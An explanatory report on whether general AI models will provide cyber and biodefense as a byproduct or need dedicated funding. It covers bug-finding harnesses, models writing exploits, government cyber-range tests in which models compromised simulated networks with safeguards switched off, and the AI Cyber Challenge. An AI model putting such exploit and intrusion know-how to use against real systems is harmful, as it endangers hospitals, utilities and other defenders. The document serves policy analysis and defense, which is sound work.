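# Will general AI models supply cyber and biological defense without dedicated funding?

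## The question, the two views and the steps from a model to a protected system

General AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are trained for many tasks. In 2026 the best of them became very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to crash a machine, steal data or take control of it. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. General models can help write both, so the same progress strengthens attackers and defenders. Similarly, a model with extensive knowledge of genetics may help somebody make a dangerous virus, and may also help a health agency notice one early.

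People disagree about whether defense needs its own funding. The byproduct view is that general models will supply defense anyway, because companies already spend enormous sums improving these models at everything. The dedicated-investment view is that defense still needs its own tools, data, integration work and deployment, which someone has to fund deliberately. A government or charity that wants to fund defense has to take a side, at least implicitly. If the byproduct view is right, a grant for an AI bug-finder may buy something that would have appeared within the year anyway. But if funders rely on that view and it is wrong, hospitals and water utilities will face attackers with much better tools while their own systems stay the same.

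### From a flaw to a protected machine

Before a flaw in a program stops being a danger, somebody has to find it, check that it is real, fix it, release the fixed version and install that version on every machine that runs the program.

To find flaws, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it code, tools, instructions and checks. A harness can be simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Anthropic used with Claude Mythos Preview, the general model that found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks of testing that spring. The harness puts a program and its source code in an isolated container, gives the model a short paragraph of instructions to find a vulnerability, and lets it read the code and run the program to test its guesses. The model first ranks the files by how likely they are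 to contain interesting bugs. Many copies then work in parallel, each on a different file, so that they do not all find the same bug.

Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. Anthropic had the model review its own reports, then paid security contractors to validate them before sending them on, often to maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Maintainers review changes to a project and release new versions, often as volunteers, and a false report wastes hours of their time. Finders normally tell maintainers about a flaw privately and give them time to fix it before it becomes public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's time limit is 90 days plus a further 45.

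The software's developers must then write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and publish a new release that contains it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that once a flaw is public, attackers can go after unpatched systems while the organizations that use the software are still updating thousands or even millions of machines. General models have shortened the time attackers need. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits given only a public vulnerability number and a pointer to the code change that fixed the flaw, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. A published patch can therefore leave anyone who is slow to install it worse off for a while.

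When Anthropic published its account on April 7, 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. The figure was low partly because testing had begun only weeks earlier and Anthropic was holding back reports to avoid flooding maintainers. Still, it gives a sense of how far finding vulnerabilities can get ahead of the later steps, including patching.

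### Two ways to do the arithmetic

Suppose that a flaw has some chance of getting through each step once it has got through the one before. The protected share, meaning the share of flaws that end up closed on a given machine, is then a product. Counting release and installation together as "deploy", it is:

protected share = find × check × fix × deploy

In a made-up example, if the chance of finding a flaw is 0.3 and each of the other three chances is 0.5, the protected share is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4%. If a much better model raises the chance of finding a flaw to 0.9, the protected share triples to about 11%, but almost nine in ten flaws are still open. Even a model that found every flaw would only raise the share to 12.5%.

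If "find" stays at 0.3 and the other three steps rise from 0.5 to 0.8, the share rises to about 15%, which is more than a perfect finder achieves with the other steps at 0.5. Raising "find" to 0.9 as well brings the share to about 46%. Improving checking, fixing and deploying therefore adds roughly 12 percentage points when the finder is poor and 35 when it is good. So better general models can make money spent on the later steps more valuable, which counts against treating the arrival of such models as a reason to stop spending.

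The other model concerns capacity. If each step can handle only a limited number of flaws a month, long-run output equals the smallest of those capacities. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, said in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). If a team in that position could check and fix 20 a month (an invented figure), it would clear everything at nine a month, but at 70 its backlog would grow by 50 a month. An AI model that doubled the reports to 140 would raise that growth to 120 a month without increasing the number fixed. The larger backlog would be dangerous in itself if attackers with similar models were finding the same flaws.

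With a fixed staff, the capacity model is probably more accurate, because an overloaded maintainer does not get more done when more reports arrive. Neither model shows which steps AI can improve, though. Carlini and colleagues write that general AI models can already do first-round triage, remove duplicate reports, draft patches and help defenders move off old systems. The byproduct view can hold under either model if AI increases capacity at every step at once, but not if it improves "find" and leaves "install" unchanged.

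Biodefense has its own steps: sampling, sequencing, analysis and response. Someone collects wastewater or swabs from travelers and patients. A laboratory then reads the genetic material, ideally by metagenomic sequencing, which reads everything in a sample without targeting a particular organism. An analyst or a program has to recognize that something in the data is new and dangerous. The response requires tests, masks, drugs and people to distribute them. A general model works on information, so it helps most directly with analysis, but it cannot analyze samples that nobody has collected. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that attackers are limited mostly by information and hands-on know-how, while defenders are limited mostly by manufacturing capacity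 and physical infrastructure. If so, widely available AI eases the attackers' constraint more than the defenders'.

### Three claims in one word

People who call defense a "byproduct" of general progress may mean any of three things. The skill claim is that defensive ability emerges without training aimed at defense. The tool claim is that usable defensive tools follow from that skill at little extra cost. The reach claim is that these tools get to the people who need them without dedicated funding. Evidence for one claim is often treated as evidence for all three, although they are separate.

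The skill claim is the best supported. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for it.

The enthusiast's case on tools comes from *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026), a blog post that draws on 15 years of paid work finding and exploiting flaws. Ptacek had imagined a dedicated security agent equipped with code indexers, model checkers and other specialist tools. Carlini instead used a script that anyone could write in 15 minutes. It repeats one prompt for every file and then asks the model to verify each report, with a success rate of almost 100%. Ptacek connects this with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that methods simply using more data and computing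 power keep outperforming those built on human expertise.

But a model can have the skill to find flaws without being a usable tool, as a small test that Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* shows. Fort, whose company AISLE builds AI systems for finding and fixing flaws, gave seven models a function from the FreeBSD operating system that contained a known vulnerability, and then the repaired version of the same function. Every model spotted the flaw every time, but only one consistently recognized the repaired code as safe. The others raised false alarms in some or all of their runs. A maintainer could not use such a detector without a lot of additional checking, and Fort concludes that the value lies in the system more than in the model. The test was limited, since most of the models were cheap ones and they answered a single prompt with no way to run the code. A stronger model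 in even a simple harness would do better.

Google has made statements supporting both sides of the tool claim. In April 2026 Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, said that customers should not expect a separate cyber version of Gemini because the general model was already so good at security, though he wanted companies to combine it with the right tooling and governance (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*). Three months later Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, announced a Google model with extra training in finding, validating and patching vulnerabilities. Their reason was largely cost, since a small specialized model can scan far more code for the same money. Whether this was a reversal or a refinement, Google decided that the extra work was worth funding.

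The reach claim is the weakest. Quincy Castro, the security chief of the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities that they were not equipped to fix. Many other defenders have fewer resources than banks. In his essay *Anthropic Mythos*, the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Steve Blank predicts that security gains at the top will not reach the long tail of smaller systems, which will go unpatched for years. Even Ptacek, who accepts the skill claim and most of the tool claim, disagrees with this one. He expects Chrome and the iPhone to be fine because they have money, expert staff and automatic updates. He doesn't expect the same for the routers and printers in regional banks and hospitals, because someone has to drive to some of them and press a button to patch them.

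### Whose money counts

Both views accept that defense costs money. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox team worked around the clock with general models from February 2026, and that one release of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. ("Zero-days" are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.) Mozilla warned that other teams may need to "reprioritize everything else" to do the same. This is an organization's ordinary spending on its own product, which is consistent with the byproduct view.

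Dedicated funding is money that a government, a charity or a company spends specifically to produce or deploy defense, beyond protecting its own systems. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups counts. So does Gold Eagle, the program that the US government launched in July 2026 to receive reports of vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell project is a borderline case. It is a commercial service that secures open-source packages for Red Hat's business customers, but other users of those packages would also benefit if the fixes were added to the public versions. The two views differ over how much of the necessary work will be done out of ordinary self-interest.

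### The case for each view

The byproduct case is that model developers want better coding models because customers pay for them, and better coding models find more bugs. Software owners want fewer bugs and will use whatever finds them cheaply, so a public program would duplicate what the market is about to do. David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, has come close to making this whole argument. *AI is changing cyber offense and defense* (Lokmat Times, 2026) reports on posts in which he argues that the bugs are already in the code, that using AI to find and patch them will harden systems, and that after a "big upgrade cycle" the market will probably settle into a new balance between AI offense and AI defense. But he adds that defenders must get the models before attackers do. According to Mozilla, a well-designed program has a finite number of flaws, so cheap discovery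 should eventually exhaust them, which is a reason to expect the balance to favor defense.

*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives the clearest account of the economic case against early dedicated funding, which it sets out to answer. It lists several ways in which early spending may achieve nothing. Private investors may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity funds an application, investors may reduce their own spending by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. Automation may later make the same work trivially cheap to repeat, or new models may make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. These objections are serious, and supporters of dedicated funding partly concede them. IFP's *preparing for launch* (August 2025) gives an example where waiting may be wise. Proving mathematically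 that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been extremely expensive at the time, but better models could suddenly make it affordable.

The case for dedicated investment begins with incentives. IFP argues that no law of computer science or economics makes defensive capabilities grow in step with offensive ones, and that markets tend to undersupply public goods, which benefit people whether or not they paid. Secure open-source libraries and early warning of epidemics are close to textbook examples. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba makes a similar argument for the OpenAI Foundation, which in June 2026 was finalizing more than $130 million in grants across biology, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba writes that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe," and that because large companies can spend heavily to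 secure their own systems, the foundation expects to put significant resources into important institutions that have less. The argument is notable because the foundation is tied to a company that builds general models, which would have good reason to advertise safety as a free benefit of them.

The market may also deliver defenses too late. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) grants that market forces will produce most valuable applications not long after they become possible. But when capabilities move this fast, speeding up a defense by a few months can decide whether it arrives before or after the attack it is meant to stop, and a market may need a year or two to adjust. Fist and colleagues say Chinese and openly downloadable models trail the American frontier by about eight months. From this they estimate that Chinese organizations would be able to deploy a model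 as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026. They want a three-year national effort, "Operation Patchlight", to give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing power, and $80 million a year for a federal system that looks for new pathogens in samples from travelers, wastewater and clinics.

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition because it updates itself, while hospital printers mostly do not.

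## How bug-finding skill emerged from general training

Hunting for vulnerabilities is mostly ordinary programming work. A researcher reads unfamiliar code, works out what its author assumed, and thinks of an input that would violate that assumption, then runs the program to test the guess. The guess is usually wrong, so the researcher adds logging, revises the guess and tries again, sometimes for days. Programmers follow the same process when they chase everyday bugs, and AI companies have spent heavily on models that can do it because customers pay for good coding models.

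Carlini and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as working in nearly the same way, including adding debugging code to check a guess more closely. Little in this loop is specific to security apart from the goal.

Reasoning and persistence matter as much as knowledge of code. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The flaw came from two mistakes, one harmless by itself and the other in code that could run only if a number met two conditions that seem to contradict each other. The model found that the harmless mistake, combined with the way computers store numbers, let a number meet both conditions. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, and this was the most serious flaw it found.

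Fuzzing, the older automated method, feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. It needs no understanding of the code, and the crashes it reports are real, but it finds only the flaws its inputs happen to trigger. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and much of that testing is fuzzing. Mythos Preview still found a flaw there that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. The flaw appears only when a single video frame has tens of thousands of slices, while real video uses a handful. Random files are very unlikely to contain such a frame, but a model that reads the code can detect that one part of the program counts slices without limit while another has room for only a limited number. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a real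 attack.

### From Big Sleep to Claude Opus 4.6

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence on AI and vulnerability research, found that in 2024 language models mostly performed single steps inside processes that people had designed. For example, a model might write the small test programs that a fuzzer needs or draft a fix for an alert from another tool.

Google's Big Sleep was an early exception. In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024), the company's vulnerability research team, announced that this AI agent had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. The developers fixed it the day they received the report. Google's researchers could not find the flaw by fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

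The programmer Willison (2024) noted that Big Sleep was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model, which supports the claim that bug-finding skill emerged from general training. But Google had also built a research framework around the model, partly to catch variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and finding a variant of a known flaw is easier than finding a flaw with no starting point. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw before attackers could use it (The Hacker News, *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability*, 2025).

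By then other systems were catching up. Lbath and colleagues record these results for 2025:

- In May, maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit.
- Around June, programs on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of vulnerabilities, had judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the XBOW agent to be genuine.
- In August, an agent for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it had reported.
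- By October, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects.

AI agents could find, confirm and fix real vulnerabilities without human help about half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But these agents were purpose-built systems wrapped around language models, so their results reflect the engineering as well as the models.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading general model before Mythos Preview, needed less supporting software. Anthropic used it to search Firefox and reported 112 bugs to Mozilla, all of them real. The model was much worse at exploiting bugs. It made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, and produced a working exploit only twice. If progress had stopped there, general training would have helped defenders much more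 than attackers.

### What Mythos Preview added

Anthropic put very little engineering around Mythos Preview. Each copy of the model received a short prompt and one file, and a final copy screened out false reports and flaws that would affect almost nobody. People almost never intervened after the first prompt. Anthropic had used the same simple harness in earlier bug hunts, so the harness probably does not explain the improvement. Memorization probably does not explain it either, because the team looked for previously unknown flaws that the model could not have seen in training.

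The cleanest comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is an internal Anthropic test on about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into their code and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 (an ordinary crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3, and neither reached level 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, at least twice as many as either earlier model, plus a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched targets. It also wrote 181 working exploits for the Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had mostly failed to exploit.

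Tests designed by academics gave similar results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running code of its choice, on 21 of them. No other model did so with the same harness, although one did on two flaws with a proprietary harness. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws with a two-hour limit and some protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran these trials, but the designers of ExploitBench verified the results on their test.

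The best-known evidence from real software comes from Mozilla, which fixed in a single Firefox release the 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives good reasons not to treat 271 as a measure of how much better Mythos Preview was than its predecessors at finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search probably rose sharply in the same weeks, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.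 The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already run several AI scanners over their code when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's large jump was in writing exploits, where it puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend. In finding flaws, the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The Firefox figure is consistent with this. It is strong evidence that a general model and a determined team can remove hundreds of real flaws from well-tested code, but does little to show that only Mythos Preview could have done it.

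### The AI Security Institute's tests

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how its models look, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is a useful check. AISI has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. It first questioned them in chat, then gave them capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a prepared target to retrieve a hidden "flag". Later it built cyber ranges, simulated networks of many machines.

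AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

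Capture-the-flag challenges test skills one at a time, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to complete all 32. The conditions were easy, because AISI gave the model access to the network, nobody was defending it, and AISI did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it could not tell from this test whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

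In December AISI had a partial answer. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer."

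The table shows AISI's results on all three ranges. The May figures come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The costs cover model usage only.

| Range | Model | Complete solves | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company network) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |
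| Cooling Tower (network with industrial equipment) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none | not given |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

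The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. The network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' skill than of how real attacks would go. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved all of the evaluation's vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

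Constantin reports that, to solve Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Those are the habits of a good programmer or scientist, and a model could plausibly pick them up from general training.

### Was the skill unplanned?

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and other developers' results make that believable. In 2024, Big Sleep used a general model to find a real flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also two to three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, came out four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, it developed complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Several developers reached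 similar skill within months of one another, so a secret method at one company is unlikely to explain it.

That pattern would also appear if all of them were training on security tasks, though, and "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. Public code and text are full of past vulnerabilities, the patches that fixed them and discussions of both, so any model trained on them has had some security training. Anthropic also regularly tests its models on the thousand open-source projects described above. These tests don't train the models, but a company that tracks a score may come to favor whatever raises it. Only Anthropic knows exactly which tasks went into the training.

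It is similarly unclear whether Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend because of an unusually large general improvement or because of something specific to security. General progress also appears to improve some security skills faster than others. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but scored almost the same on evading detection (52% versus 51%).

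Since Mythos Preview, developers have begun to treat security as a product. Google has specially trained Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Epoch AI's benchmark data includes an OpenAI variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber. The name alone doesn't establish whether the OpenAI variant had extra training or only refuses fewer requests. OpenAI also classifies its models by cyber skill. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. AISI said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

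The newest models are therefore weaker evidence than the models of 2024 to early 2026 that bug-finding skill emerges without being planned. This may not matter much to a funder, because if companies train on security tasks that customers will pay for, models still gain the skill without a grant. But the stronger version of the byproduct view, in which nobody has to aim at security, fails.

### How much depends on an automatic check

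Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail are memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, allow such mistakes. These bugs are also unusually easy to confirm. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects the errors as a program runs, so a model's wrong guesses can be discarded with almost no effort. Anthropic chose these bugs partly for that reason, and partly because its researchers knew the field and the easy bugs had already been found. This choice is a large part of why all 112 of the model's 112 reports were correct.

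Logic bugs are harder to detect because the program does something its designers did not intend, such as letting someone log in without a password, but it doesn't crash and no tool reports an error. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview reliably finds these bugs too, and they list complete login bypasses in web applications and weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries. But they give no success rate, and they acknowledge that they cannot confirm logic bugs with the near-perfect reliability they had for memory bugs. None of the web application flaws they had reported had been patched yet, so they could not publish the details.

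Some outside evidence suggests that the skill extends beyond memory bugs. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 publicly recorded vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, with increases in every class. But only 2% to 3% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI.

Smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, offer a more controlled test. Cheng and colleagues gave models contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract, and it stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model. Smart contracts are very different from a browser written in C++, but success is just as easy to check, by seeing whether the money moved. It is equally easy to check whether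 a model has found a hidden flag or taken over a simulated network.

The strongest results seem to depend more on having an automatic check than on memory safety. Much less has been measured where a person has to decide whether a program's behavior is a flaw or a feature. Automatic checks also make it harder to tell whether a skill emerged from general training, because a confirmed crash provides an unambiguous score that makes the skill easy to train deliberately.

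### Why attackers get the same skill

Lbath and colleagues divide vulnerability research into four tasks: finding a flaw, proving it is real, patching it and checking the patch. They judge that only patching is primarily defensive. Offense and defense overlap most in proving a flaw is real, because the most convincing proof is often a working exploit. In Anthropic's work on FreeBSD, another operating system, the researchers might have dismissed a 17-year-old flaw as impossible to exploit if they had only read the source code, since standard protections should have blocked any attack. Mythos Preview's exploit showed that those protections happened not to cover that spot, and that anyone on the internet could take full control of an affected server. Maintainers need to know this to decide what to fix first, but an attacker could use the same exploit without any further work.

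People without security training can also use the models to find and exploit flaws. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This ability would help an untrained criminal as well as, at least in principle, a small hospital with no security staff. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models of this level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and that writing exploits would then take far less expertise.

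Carlini and colleagues think defenders will benefit more in the long run, and they cite fuzzing as a precedent. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defense. The comparison is fair, but it supports the byproduct view less than it might seem to. One of their own examples is OSS-Fuzz, which devotes significant resources to fuzzing important open-source software. Both sides had access to the technique, and defenders benefited so much partly because someone paid to run it on code that many others depend on.

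Attackers may also be able to adopt the new tools faster than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At that point, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, but they used cheap, capable open models and widely available hacking software to do so faster, at larger scale and at lower cost.

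## What specialized tools add to a general model

Defenders, like the attackers in the NCSC's warning, use their models with additional software that someone has to build. Whether this software deserves funding depends on how much it adds to a good general model and how soon a better model makes it unnecessary.

### Inside a harness

A harness for finding vulnerabilities has to map the code, choose targets, run many searches at once, test the findings and remove duplicates.

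Mapping helps because a flaw often depends on functions in several files, and a large program has more code than a model can read at once. Ordinary analysis software can draw a call graph, which shows which functions call which others and where outside data can end up. A harness can choose targets by letting the model rank files, as Anthropic did, or by using simple rules. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested DeepSec, an open-source harness that searches code for text patterns that often accompany flaws. An AI agent then investigates the matching files, and the same model rechecks each finding in a separate session.

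Running searches in parallel mostly takes ordinary engineering, such as containers, budgets, logs and restarts. Testing candidates and removing duplicates take more security expertise, as shown in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in which automated systems competed to find and patch flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, traced many of the systems' misses to small mistakes in these later stages. One flaw crashed its program only the second time an input ran, so systems that tried each input once discarded correct proofs. Another flaw required an error detector other than the usual Address Sanitizer. Several teams had included the right detector, but only one handled the flaw correctly. Five other flaws, all in one function, differed only by line number, and systems that grouped similar crashes together could not tell them apart.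 Stricter grouping can avoid hiding flaws in this way, but if it is too strict, maintainers receive many reports of the same flaw.

Flaws that cause no crash need even more expertise, because somebody has to define what would count as proof. Suppose a customer can open another customer's invoice by changing a number in a web address. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that tests for this flaw by logging in as two different users. It confirms a flaw only if three conditions hold, all of which a professional tester would know to check: the attacker's page contains the victim's data, the normal page does not, and the site hasn't returned a generic page.

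### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is an example of dedicated funding for tools built on general models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in 2024, and seven advanced. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second. The top three then shared $8.5 million, bringing the total prize money to more than $29 million, by DARPA's count.

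Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also contributed, each donating $350,000 in model credits (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). The finalists spent about 94% of their model budgets on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and only one team used an open model it had trained further.

In the August 2025 final, the systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models. The organizers had planted flaws in real programs. They based most of the flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them anew so that models could not have memorized the answers. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two, because developers benefit more from a fix. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's total.

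Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Some papers still give lower percentages for the final because DARPA originally said there were 70 planted flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

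| Team | Approach | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent bug-finders and eight patching agents | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Workflows designed by experts, with mid-priced models where older tools fell short | 219.4 |
| Theori | AI agents with as much autonomy as possible | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | Simple design with 23 separate AI strategies | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering a very wide range of techniques | 135.9 |
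| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly traditional fuzzing, with AI in a supporting role | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Several models in parallel or as backups | 9.6 |

These scores are a poor guide to which approach is best because they depended so heavily on reliability. Lacrosse's main server ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code. Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

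Zhang and colleagues ran basic methods on the same flaws in a laboratory to separate technique from luck. Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. A system that had reliably applied basic methods like these would have finished in the top three.

The general models helped six of the seven systems find between 7 and 16 flaws that the plain fuzzer had missed, often because the input had to follow a complicated format or satisfy a logical condition. Some older specialist techniques added less. Two teams used directed fuzzing, which steers tests toward a chosen part of the code, but in the tasks that involved checking a recent code change, neither found a flaw that the teams without it had missed.

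DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, but the systems weren't easy to use. *OSS-CRS* (2026) found that all seven depended on the contest's infrastructure or a particular cloud service, or were hard to take apart. The project built a standard interface, moved the winning system onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used their technology in real critical software. So even after a successful public program had paid for the tools and released them for free, they needed more work before outsiders could benefit.

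### General agents against purpose-built ones

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) ran a controlled comparison of four patching designs on 19 flaws in Java programs from the contest. Each design received the source code, an input that caused a crash, the code change that had introduced the flaw and a set of tests. A patch counted as a success if it stopped the crash and the program still passed its tests.

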